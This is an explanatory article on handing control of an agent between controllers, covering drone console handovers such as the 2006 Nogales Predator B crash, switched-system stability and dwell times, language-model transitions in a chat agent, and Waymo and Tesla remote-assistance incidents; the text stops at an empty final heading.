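# Accountability and Consistent Behavior When an Agent Changes Controllers

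## What does it mean for one agent to have several controllers?

In robotics and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, such as an aircraft with no crew on board, a driverless car, or a program that answers customers' messages. For many agents, the person or program making the decisions can change. A drone's pilot may hand control to another pilot at a different ground station. A car may drive itself and then need its owner to steer, and a company may replace the language model behind its chat assistant overnight. People outside usually still treat such an agent as one thing, with one registration number or one name.

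The controller is whoever or whatever selects the agent's actions at a given time. It can be a person, an automated policy (a program that turns sensor readings into actions) or a particular version of a model. A handover is a change from one controller to another. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) treats the robot's hardware as a resource that a human operator and a piece of software both have the right to control. An operator who has the right to take over at any moment is not the controller until they do so.

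Research on adjustable autonomy, the study of agents that vary how much they decide for themselves, offers a more general account. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes an agent that faces a decision and a set of entities, human or software, that could each make it. The set usually includes the agent itself. The agent can pass the decision to any member, any number of times, but with no guarantee of when an answer will come or how good it will be. If it passes the decision by email, it may not even know whether the recipient has read the message. A decision can therefore have no controller between the time the agent hands it over and the time the recipient takes it up.

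### Three kinds of handover

Control can pass from one human to another, which is what "handover" ordinarily means in aviation. ICAO's *Frequently Used Terms*, a glossary from the United Nations aviation agency, defines it as the passing of piloting control between remote pilot stations. Because the definition refers to stations, it also covers a pilot who moves control to a second console. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, identified a switch between consoles, made without the checklist, as the probable cause of a drone crash in Arizona in 2006.

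Control can also pass between a human and an automated policy. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, covers "Level 3" cars, which drive themselves under set conditions but need a person ready to take over. When such a car can no longer handle the driving, it issues a request to intervene. In one of the standard's examples, a radar sensor fails, and the automated system keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down so that the person can take over in an orderly way. In another, a tire blows out, and the person takes over after feeling the car pull. Drivers often hand control to the automation by pressing a button, as when they switch on cruise control, but de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, point out that automation can also take control unasked, as in emergency braking.

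In the newest kind of handover, one model replaces another. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent built on a language model as a triple, A = (M, Σ, P). M is the model. Σ is the external state, meaning the role description, memories and standing rules that the operator stores outside the model and loads into it. P is the interaction protocol, which consists of the task, the prompt format and the framing of the situation. A model transition replaces M with M′ and leaves Σ and P unchanged. Operators do this routinely to upgrade, to save money, or because a supplier has withdrawn the old model. A departing pilot can brief the next one and answer questions, but a new model can learn about the old one's dealings only through the external state.

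### Traded and blended control

All the handovers above are examples of traded control, in which controllers take turns. Two controllers can also act at once. De Winter and colleagues trace the distinction to a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who described a human and a computer as "sharing" control when they work on the same task at the same time and "trading" it when they work on it at different times.

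Blended control combines the two inputs into a single action. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the simplest formula for a car:

u_s = λu_h + (1 − λ)u_c

Here u_h is the driver's input, u_c is the automated system's input, and u_s is what the vehicle receives. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The human has full control at λ = 1, the automation has full control at λ = 0, and they share control in between. If a driver steers 4 degrees to the left while the automation steers 6 degrees to the right, and λ is one half, the result is 1 degree to the right, which matches neither input. The weight may also change continuously as the car moves, so control can shift from one to the other without any moment that an investigator could identify as the handover.

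How the inputs are combined affects what the driver knows. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the same steering wheel, so the driver can feel the automation's push, and the angle of the steering wheel still determines the angle of the road wheels. In the other main design, software mixes the two signals after they leave the controls, so the car may turn by an angle that does not match how far the driver turned the steering wheel. Both designs combine two inputs into one action, so they count as blended control in the broad sense, although de Winter and colleagues use the word "blending" only for the software version.

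A driver can share and trade control on the same journey. A driver who uses haptic steering assistance and adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car ahead) shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed. So the question of who is in control may need a separate answer for each input.

Even specialists confuse the terms. Wang and colleagues swap the two classic definitions in their introduction. Many engineers use "shared control" for any cooperation between person and machine, so Chiou and colleagues use it only for the mixing of inputs. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, reviewed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 and counted 32 that used input blending and 12 that used traded control. But they searched for work on shared control and shared autonomy, so the count is a poor guide to how common traded control is.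 It is very common in driving research, where de Winter and colleagues cite a review of 129 experiments on how fast drivers take over from an automated system.

### Advice and control

A warning light that prompts a driver to brake is not a controller, because the driver still decides and acts. De Winter and colleagues exclude warnings and decision support from shared control for this reason. With driverless cars, a remote human advises the machine instead.

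SAE International distinguishes between remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle when its automated system meets a situation it cannot manage, but the system continues to perform the whole driving task. In remote driving, a person performs some or all of that task in real time, including steering, braking and acceleration, and has authority to overrule the system. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance slightly more narrowly, excluding any immediate safety-critical intervention.

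Most American operators say that their remote staff advise the vehicle rather than control it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that its specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that robotaxi staff respond to specific requests and that the automated system can use or reject what they send. Tesla is an exception. It told Markey that its remote staff may take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 miles per hour and never exceeding 10. A Tesla employee can therefore begin a session as an adviser and finish it as a driver, which is a reason to classify each act separately and give little weight to the job title.

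The distinction is clear in theory, but it depends on the vehicle doing more with the advice than obeying it. An example from SAE International shows how small that difference can be. A vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and gives the vehicle "the instruction" to proceed. If the vehicle then examines the object again and would stay put on finding something solid, the human has supplied evidence and the automated system has made the decision. If the vehicle simply goes, the human has decided whether it moves, and the automation only carries out the movement. By the definition of a controller given earlier, the remote assistant selected that action, even without steering the vehicle.

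An automated system can also check some human input better than others. It may see that a cyclist has entered the path a human has just proposed, and wait; Waymo has published video of a case like this. It is less able to check a human's answer to a question it asked because its own sensors left the matter in doubt. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus that was loading children after a remote worker wrongly answered "No" to its query about the bus's signals, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the incident as a reason to doubt the industry's assurance that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. However, Waymo told the senator that its cars sometimes ask for context when they could confidently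 proceed without it, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before a human replies.

Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, would replace the whole test. He argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that what matters is whether the remote person's decision can harm road users. That is a good test of whether the job needs training and oversight, but it seems too broad as a test of control. A mapmaker's error can also harm road users, and nobody would say the mapmaker was driving. A narrower test is whether anything between the human's answer and the vehicle's movement could have changed the outcome.

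### An invented example

Suppose an online shop answers its customers through a chat agent called Robin. In the morning, a language model, A, writes Robin's replies. At noon a human employee takes over the conversations, and in the afternoon the shop puts another model, B, in charge. Both models run on the same external state, which contains Robin's role description, the shop's refund rules and notes on earlier conversations. The employee can read all of it.

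A customer writes at ten in the morning to say that her kettle arrived cracked. Model A replies with a message that any customer would take as a promise of a full refund. She writes again at noon and at four to ask when the money will come, and every reply she receives appears under the name Robin.

The agent is Robin, and the shop is its principal, the organization on whose behalf it acts. Control passes from an automated policy to a human employee at noon, then to a different automated policy, model B, in the afternoon. The change from the morning's model to model B is also a model transition, even though a person was in control between them. Only one of the three controllers is in control at any time. If a model had drafted replies at noon and the employee had chosen among them, the model would have been an adviser, but an employee who sent every draft unread would have been a controller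 in name only. Whether the refund promise binds the employee and model B is a separate question from who was in control when Robin made it.

### Consistent behavior and accountability

When something goes wrong, people tend to confuse causal responsibility, accountability and liability. A controller is causally responsible for an outcome if its choice made a difference to what happened. Accountability is the duty to explain an action and answer for it. Someone who did not choose the action can still be accountable for it, as when a manager answers for a clerk. Liability is the narrower, legal duty to bear the costs.

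In remote assistance, the party that causes a crash may not be the party held responsible for it. Koopman complains that under the industry's position, a remote worker's mistaken information could directly cause a crash, yet the worker would have no responsibility because it stays with the computer. The party said to be responsible would then be a machine that cannot explain itself to a court or pay anyone. In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, the journalist Junko Yoshida asks whether an injured person should sue over the automated driver, the company, the remote assistant or the contractor that employs the assistant.

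Behavioral continuity, which is distinct from all three, is the degree to which an agent acts after a handover as it would have acted before it. For language models, an operator can measure this, at least in principle, by giving the old and new models the same situation many times. Kang and colleagues count a change of behavior as drift only if it exceeds the variation between separate runs of the same model. If model A would have turned the kettle customer away once in ten runs, a single refusal from model B is weak evidence of drift. They also separate continuity from quality, because an agent may behave differently from before even if the new model performs well and the external state improves its performance. For human controllers, continuity is largely a matter of judgment, because the noon employee can't respond to the same message twice under the same conditions.

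Continuity and accountability can each exist without the other. Suppose that model B treats refund requests exactly as model A did, and that both wrongly refuse one customer in twenty. Robin's behavior is consistent, but if the shop blames its software supplier, the supplier blames the company that made the model, and nobody has kept a record, then no one answers for the refusals. Now suppose instead that model B tells the kettle customer she can have only store credit, which contradicts what Robin said in the morning. If a manager then reads the log, explains to her which model wrote which message, and pays the refund, the shop has answered for the change in Robin's behavior.

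More continuity is sometimes worse, because the purpose of a handover is often to change what the agent does. A driver grabs the wheel to stop the car from making a mistake, and Chiou and colleagues want the most capable controller to take over at any given moment. If model A's promise had violated the shop's rules, a perfectly faithful successor would keep making promises like it. There is no similar argument for less accountability after a handover. A smooth handover can make accountability harder to obtain, since a customer who notices no change has no reason to ask which controller wrote the message she relied on.

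## Why can a handover fail when both controllers are competent?

A handover can fail even when either controller could have done the whole job alone, because something goes wrong in the passing of control itself. The crash of a Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, on April 25, 2006, was largely a failure of this sort. US Customs and Border Protection owned the drone and used it to watch the Mexican border at night, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots. The drone, which had a 66-foot wingspan, crashed within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody. It was the first crash of an unmanned aircraft that the NTSB investigated, according to *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine.

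### One lever with two functions

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. Normally a pilot flew from one and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could transfer control of the aircraft to the agent's. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, explains that each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on what the console was being used for.

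| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris wider |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Aft | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. Before the handover, both levers were in the right place, forward for flying and in the middle for filming. But once the agent's console took over the flying, the middle position became the command to stop the engine.

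The pilot had taken over from a colleague at 3:00 a.m. after a normal briefing. About half an hour later, a screen on his console went blank, and when it came back the data from the aircraft had frozen. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) lists 16 such lockups since the previous December, including two just before this flight took off. A technician had dealt with the latest trouble by swapping the two consoles' main processor cards.

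The pilot decided to move to the agent's console. The emergency checklist gave five settings to verify on the console taking control. He checked the first two, the stability system and the ignition, but did not match the levers to those on the console he was leaving. He told investigators he had not used the checklist and had been in a "hurry".

Control passed at 3:32:57. Four seconds later an engine-out warning appeared low on the console, among several other highlighted warnings. On the pilot's usual console, engine readings also appeared on the head-up display and turned red when they fell too low. The agent's console did not normally show them, because a camera operator has no use for them. An alarm sounded, but the station used one tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant the satellite link had dropped. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but did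 not know why.

He suspected that the second console had locked up too. It had not, and the NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine had he recognized the failure quickly. Instead, the crew switched off the ground transmitter. A Predator that loses contact flies a preprogrammed route. The procedure called for a climb to 15,000 feet, but the pilot who set up the mission had entered an initial altitude of 9,000 feet, and nobody had updated it. Without an engine, the aircraft could not climb to either height. Running on battery, it shut down its satellite link to save power, which also disabled the automatic ignition. By the time an instructor arrived from another building and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions, the aircraft had sunk below the antennas' line of sight.

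Nogales is not a clear example of two competent controllers, because the NTSB found that the pilot was not proficient in emergency procedures. He had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, whose console has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. He had not completed the training module on airborne handovers and was allowed to fly only with an instructor in the room. Still, he had flown the aircraft from his usual console without reported trouble, and the other console worked as designed. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues call the immediate error mode confusion, which means that the user overlooks which state a machine is in, so the machine behaves in a way the user doesn't expect. They argue that more training alone would be a poor remedy, since designers should plan for operators who make mistakes.

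### An earlier engine stop, and the interlock

Much the same thing had happened to a different crew in July 2004, when the Coast Guard was testing an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B. The trial took place in Alaska, according to the Coast Guard's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. Williams (2006), a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the event in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, published in the month of the Nogales crash. The left console malfunctioned, and the crew moved control to the right one. This took long enough for the aircraft to begin its lost-contact routine. As the right console came online, the engine stopped, apparently because a fuel control there was in the wrong position. The pilot restarted the engine using a checklist and climbed back to the original altitude. Williams got the details from a personal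 communication, but the NTSB confirms the outline.

Two crews had now stopped an engine by changing consoles, which is a good reason to blame the design as well as the pilot. After Nogales, someone proposed an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action until a condition is met. The ground station would block the transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions, so the Nogales pilot would have had to push one lever forward before he could complete the transfer.

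The NTSB could not judge whether the change would work, because neither the border agency nor General Atomics had released the details. Concannon and Worrells report in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System* that the company later changed its software and hardware to prevent accidental shutdowns, but do not say whether it adopted the interlock. In their 2012 survey, 34 of 39 crew members agreed that their aircraft had measures against such shutdowns. Their agreement is weak evidence about a rare failure, and Concannon worked for General Atomics. In the same survey, 21 of the 39 disagreed that designers had built modern human-factors engineering into the operators' controls.

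However, an interlock can delay an urgent handover. If the failing console can no longer report its lever positions, an interlock that needs readings from both consoles would keep control at the failing one. A safer version might compare the new console's levers with the last commands the aircraft received.

### Settings, knowledge and authority

Matching the levers would have kept the engine running at Nogales, but settings are only part of what must match in a handover. Williams found problems with control transfer in almost every drone system, and some were unrelated to a misplaced lever on the new console.

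In one case, a maintenance worker switched off the autopilot of an Army Hunter drone and forgot to switch it back on. The pilot who flew the takeoff stood outdoors, watched the aircraft and steered with a hand-held control box, so it made no difference that the autopilot was off. Control then passed to a pilot inside the ground station, who flew by setting a heading, speed and altitude for the autopilot to follow. This pilot had no reason to expect the autopilot to be off, did not notice the descent and could not save the aircraft. This is a better example than Nogales of a failed handover between two capable controllers, because both pilots were using their normal methods and only the second needed to know about the fault.

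A handover can also fail when a command authorized only for one aircraft reaches another. An Army crew sent an "engine kill" command to a Shadow drone that had been damaged in a failed automatic landing. The drone's antenna was damaged, so the command never arrived, and the ground station's software kept waiting for an acknowledgment. When the crew then took control of a second Shadow on its approach to land, the pending command went to that aircraft and stopped its engine, causing it to crash.

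Authority was unclear at Nogales too. The pilot told investigators that he decided to cut the ground link. The technician said that he told the pilot they needed to cut it, and then switched off the circuit breaker himself.

Williams suggests "yoked" stations, which would match every setting on the receiving console to the sending console before control passes. Yoking would correct mismatches that an interlock only detects, and it would automate the matching that people do by hand with a handover checklist. But the new pilot could receive a copied setting without knowing what it means. In the Hunter case, the copied settings would have included a switched-off autopilot.

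Knowledge is therefore the hardest of the three to transfer. Tvaryanas (2006), in the US Air Force review *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, expected operators to temporarily lose some awareness of the situation and the aircraft's systems after a changeover. He found no human-factors studies of drone handovers, so he reasoned from research in other areas, such as air traffic control. Accident reports cannot replace such studies, because they leave out handovers in which a mismatch did no harm.

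### Bumpless transfer

Bumpless transfer, a standard method in control engineering, matches only the command that the machine receives. Engineers set the incoming controller's internal memory so that its first output equals the outgoing controller's current output, which prevents a jolt at the moment of the switch.

Take a heater that passes from manual to automatic control. A common type of automatic controller calculates its output as

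u = Ke + I

where e is the error (how many degrees the room is below its target), K is a fixed gain, and I is a running total built up from past errors. Suppose that a person has set the heater to 60 percent power, the room is 2 degrees too cold, and K is 5 percent per degree. If the automatic controller starts with I = 0, its first output is 10 percent, and the heater's power drops by 50 points just when the room needs warming. To avoid this, the engineer sets I = 60 − (5 × 2) = 50. The first output is then 60 percent, and the controller adjusts the power from there. The equivalent at Nogales would have been for the second console's first fuel command to be "open", wherever its lever happened to be.

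Bumpless transfer copies the outgoing controller's command whether or not it was good, which is a drawback when the handover is meant to correct a mistake. It also applies only at the moment of the switch, and repeated handovers can cause harm that builds up afterwards.

### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

Suppose that two numbers, x and y, measure how far a machine is from its target in two respects, so that (0, 0) is exactly on target. Two controllers are available, and each makes the numbers change at its own rates (x′ means the rate of change of x):

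Controller 1: x′ = −x + 10y, y′ = −100x − y

Controller 2: x′ = −x + 100y, y′ = −10x − y

In matrix form these are A₁ = [[−1, 10], [−100, −1]] and A₂ = [[−1, 100], [−10, −1]], a pair that appears in course slides from TU Delft. Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i. The real part, −1, means that the distance from the target dies away in proportion to e^(−t). The imaginary part, 31.6, means that the state circles the target about five times per unit of time as it approaches. Either controller alone will bring the machine to its target from any starting point.

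Now let them take turns. Start at (1, 0) under controller 1, which gives

x = e^(−t) cos(31.6t), y = −√10 e^(−t) sin(31.6t)

After a quarter of a circle, at about t = 0.05, x reaches zero and the state is about (0, −3.0). If controller 2 then takes over until y reaches zero, which takes another 0.05, the state becomes (−9.05, 0). Controller 1 alone would have brought it to (−0.91, 0) by then. If the handovers continue in the same pattern, the state is about (82, 0) after one full circle and keeps growing without limit.

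Handovers can fail because the two controllers move the state along differently shaped paths. Under controller 1 the state follows a tall, narrow ellipse that slowly shrinks, and under controller 2 it follows a low, wide one that also shrinks. Each handover happens when the state is at the far end of one ellipse, which is the near side of the other. The next controller then carries the state out to the far end of its own ellipse. Although each controller shrinks its own ellipse, the handovers keep moving the state onto a bigger one.

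The timing of the switches matters as much as their frequency. If controller 2 instead has the first quarter-circle and controller 1 the next, the state goes from (1, 0) to about (−0.09, 0). The same two controllers, switching just as often, now bring the state to the target much faster than either would alone.

The quarter-circles all take the same time, so a simple clock could produce the harmful pattern. For systems with two variables, engineers need to check only regular patterns like this one. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) notes that such a system is stable if its state dies away exponentially under every constant and every periodic schedule. As the title indicates, this shortcut does not work in general.

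### How long each controller must stay

Controllers that stay in charge for long enough cannot produce this growth. To see how long is enough, take the quantity V = 10x² + y², which measures the size of controller 1's ellipse. Its rate of change is

V′ = 20x(−x + 10y) + 2y(−100x − y) = −20x² − 2y² = −2V

so V shrinks exactly in proportion to e^(−2t). Let r be the ordinary distance from the target, so that r² = x² + y². Then r² is never more than V, and V is never more than 10r². If controller 1 stays in charge for a time T,

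r(T)² ≤ V(T) = e^(−2T) V(0) ≤ 10e^(−2T) r(0)²

and taking square roots gives

r(T) ≤ √10 e^(−T) r(0)

The same result holds for controller 2, with V = x² + 10y². The shape of the ellipse can multiply the distance by at most √10, and the controller's shrinkage over a hold of length T multiplies it by e^(−T). The product of these factors is less than 1 when T is greater than ln(√10), or about 1.15 units of time. If every hold exceeds this threshold by at least some fixed amount, the distance falls by at least a fixed proportion from each handover to the next, wherever the handovers happen, though it may rise in between.

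In this example, 1.15 time units is almost six full circles, whereas the failure came from handing over after a quarter-circle. This limit is nearly exact, because with holds of 1.142 units starting from (1, 0), each handover again falls at the far end of an ellipse and the distance still grows by about 0.9 percent per hold.

Engineers call such a minimum holding time a dwell time. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) states that any finite set of stable linear controllers has some dwell time that makes switching among them safe. Finding the shortest one is hard, according to *Stability of Switched Linear Systems under Dwell Time Switching* (2014), so researchers usually calculate a time that is certainly long enough, as the derivation above does. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) credits Morse and Hespanha with a looser rule, the average dwell time, which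 permits some short holds if the average is long enough.

*Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) points out that a system can be stable even when every controller in it is unstable on its own. So in this branch of mathematics, having stable controllers is neither sufficient nor always necessary for the combined system to be stable.

### Humans and language models

These results apply directly to automated controllers of physical machines if linear equations describe the machine's motion well enough. An engineer who designs two autopilot modes can write down both matrices and calculate a safe holding time. The figure of 1.15 is specific to this pair of matrices and can't be applied to other pairs or to people.

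For human controllers, the mathematics is only an analogy. Nobody can write down a pilot's matrix, and the failure at Nogales came from a single handover with one wrong setting, not from unstable switching. A minimum holding time might have made matters worse there, because it would have kept control at the second console when the checklist told pilots to be ready to switch back. The equations also attach no penalty to a long hold. Human controllers need enough time to understand the situation, but their attention fades if they stay in control too long. Tvaryanas cites a study of Predator crews whose reaction times lengthened by 7 to 18 percent over an eight-hour shift, and he suggests considering a change of operator after six to ten hours.

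Testing two controllers separately does not show how they behave when they take turns, so an operator needs to test the handovers as well.

The same warning applies to language models, although the formulas don't. A holding time can't be calculated for a chat agent because there is no agreed measure of how far its replies are from a target, and no known rate at which that distance shrinks. Bumpless transfer has only a loose counterpart. The new model could finish a reply that the old one had begun, but it would write the next reply in its own way.

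Still, something like unstable switching could happen to an agent. Suppose that another customer asks Robin, the online shop's agent, for a refund. Model A begins by asking for a photograph, while the human employee begins by asking for an order number and opening a new case. Either controller alone would settle the request in three messages. If control passes after every message and each controller restarts its own procedure, the customer may never get an answer. Keeping one controller in place until the request is settled would solve the problem, much as a dwell time does. The shop would have to find out by experiment whether any real pair of controllers behaves like this.

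## What happens when a self-driving vehicle turns to a human?

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle on the road to stop for a loading school bus. It then passed the bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. The case shows that human help can lead an automated system to make a mistake after it has behaved correctly.

### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB has published an account of the incident based partly on video. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, the bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. It stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo, with nobody on board, was heading east. (International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) wrongly places it behind the bus.)

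After the Waymo stopped, three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by on the Waymo's right, and then a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

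These findings date from March 2026 and are preliminary. The NTSB was still investigating in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and it has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates that a final report will likely take 12 to 24 months, and its recommendations will not be binding. The preliminary account does not cover what the worker saw on the screen or why the worker answered "No".

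The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the worker lacked a US driver's license or was looking at outdated video. Neither explanation fits the known facts well. The Waymo staff who hold only foreign licenses work in the Philippines, but this worker was in Michigan. Waymo gives a median delay of 150 milliseconds between its cars and its American centers. The bus had been stopped long enough for four vehicles to pass it, so a delay that short would not have hidden the signals, though a frozen picture might have.

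The wording of the question may matter more. It covers two things, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so "No" could have answered either. Other drivers going past may also have suggested that the signals were off. Both explanations are guesses until the NTSB reports.

The car's own safety check could have worked as designed and still allowed the car to act on the wrong answer. Waymo told Markey that its requests for help are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time, because the automated system handles that itself. But a car can break the school bus law without coming close to hitting anything. If the lane ahead is clear, a collision check gives the car no reason to stop, even though the law exists because a child may step into that lane a moment later.

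### What the recall query implies

Waymo had tried to fix its cars' behavior around school buses before the January incident. On September 22, 2025, one of them slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had folded back, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo filed the report with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in December 2025 to recall 3,067 vehicles. The report identifies the defective component as software. Waymo said it had finished updating the cars on November 17.

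On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. NHTSA uses a recall query to examine whether a remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so opening one does not mean it has found that the remedy failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

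The query does not show whether remote workers caused the later incidents. The car in January sent a query to a human before it passed the bus, but from outside the case looks like the defect in the recall, because the car stopped for a bus and then passed it too early. An update that keeps cars from moving off early on their own would not help when a human has just told the car that the bus has no active signals. To judge the remedy, investigators will need to separate the incidents in which the car queried a human from those in which it did not. If the car sent no query in most of them, better remote staff would change little.

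The public evidence is not enough to make that separation. The Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, a Waymo stopped briefly, then proceeded while a student was crossing the street. Reuters does not mention a remote worker in that case. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added a March 25 incident to its investigation, and that Waymo had refused the district's request to suspend its cars while students were getting on and off buses. Austin is prominent partly because, as Koopman points out, its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone catching a violation as it happens.

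### What seven companies told Senator Markey

We can learn little about remote assistance from one wrong answer unless we know how many answers the workers give. Markey asked for that number on February 3, 2026, in letters to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff intervene.

Several companies gave reasons in their letters to Markey for not disclosing how often their vehicles get remote help. May Mobility said that companies do not measure interventions in a standard way, so a comparison could mislead. Waymo said that the raw number of requests is immaterial because its cars resolve most of them before anyone replies, and that detailed figures would help competitors. Motional disclosed a proportion instead of a rate. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions were about getting around unusual stationary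 obstacles, compared with about 6 percent now. The drop suggests that its cars have become better at passing obstacles, but the share could fall even if the total number of interactions rose.

Waymo's staffing figures set an upper limit on how much time its remote workers can spend attending to the cars. About 70 are on duty at any time, for a fleet that drives more than 4 million miles a week. That comes to about 11,800 hours of work a week, or roughly 10 seconds per mile. A mile of city driving takes a few minutes, so humans can attend to the cars for only a small part of the time. But 10 seconds is enough for a short answer, so workers could be giving anywhere from about one answer per mile to very few.

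Markey also asked about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the worker. His office published these one-way figures.

| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, overseas centers | 250 | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional, vehicle to worker | 300 | Not given |
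| Motional, worker to vehicle | 80 | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A car going 35 miles per hour travels about 15 feet in 300 milliseconds. That delay matters much less to someone answering a question from a stationary car than to someone steering a moving one, and Motional says its interactions usually take place at a standstill or at very low speed. Most of the wait is the time the human takes to look at the scene and choose a reply. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", during which the car keeps driving itself or stays where it is.

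The companies say that if the connection fails, the vehicle finds a safe place to stop. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can do so without help, even though it may have requested help because of the situation it is in.

According to Markey's report, every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the worker had been looking at old video. Motional said its system checks its surroundings again when it carries out a maneuver and will not proceed if an object is in the path. Waymo said it tests this ability in every software release. These claims are credible when they are about paths and obstacles.

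Some human answers, however, let the vehicle do something it would not do alone. May Mobility's staff can approve driving choices that take a vehicle "outside of its pre-approved driving behavior". The vehicle must still validate the choice, but it cannot reject it merely for being outside that behavior, because the purpose of asking is to get permission to go beyond it. In the January case, Waymo's car likewise followed a rule until a human told it, in effect, that the rule did not apply.

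Remote staff also do useful work that the cars cannot. After a Waymo struck and slightly injured a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. Motional reported no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Markey's office has announced legislation that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff and for the permitted delay, and would require companies to report more.

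### When the remote human drives

Tesla's remote staff can take over driving its cars, and three of these handovers have ended in crashes. In July 2025, soon after Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, a car failed to move forward from a stop. The safety monitor, an employee riding in the car, asked for support. A remote operator took control, gradually sped up and turned left, then drove up the curb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, a news story quoting Tesla's report to NHTSA.

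The January 2026 crash, also in Austin, began with a request for navigation help. The operator took over while the car was stationary, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour, scraping the fender and a tire. The car was carrying a safety monitor but no passengers. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) reproduces the federal filing.

The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, when a Tesla needed help to leave a dead-end residential road. The car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour while the remote operator was still recovering it. No one was injured. It was the first of the three crashes that Tesla coded as involving a remote driver, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

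In Austin in January, a Waymo remote worker gave the car false information while the car drove itself. In the Tesla crashes, remote operators were driving, so the car's ability to reject advice was no longer the main protection. The remaining protections were limits on speed and on when a session can start, which may well have kept the damage small. Each operator also had to understand an awkward location through cameras, after the automation had stopped there.

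Waymo has its own tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a high-speed road and fully onto the shoulder. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training. Electrek says this describes the Houston situation "almost exactly," but that incident happened on a dead-end residential road, not a high-speed one, and a car going 2 miles per hour could still have hit the stump.

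### Why crash counts mislead

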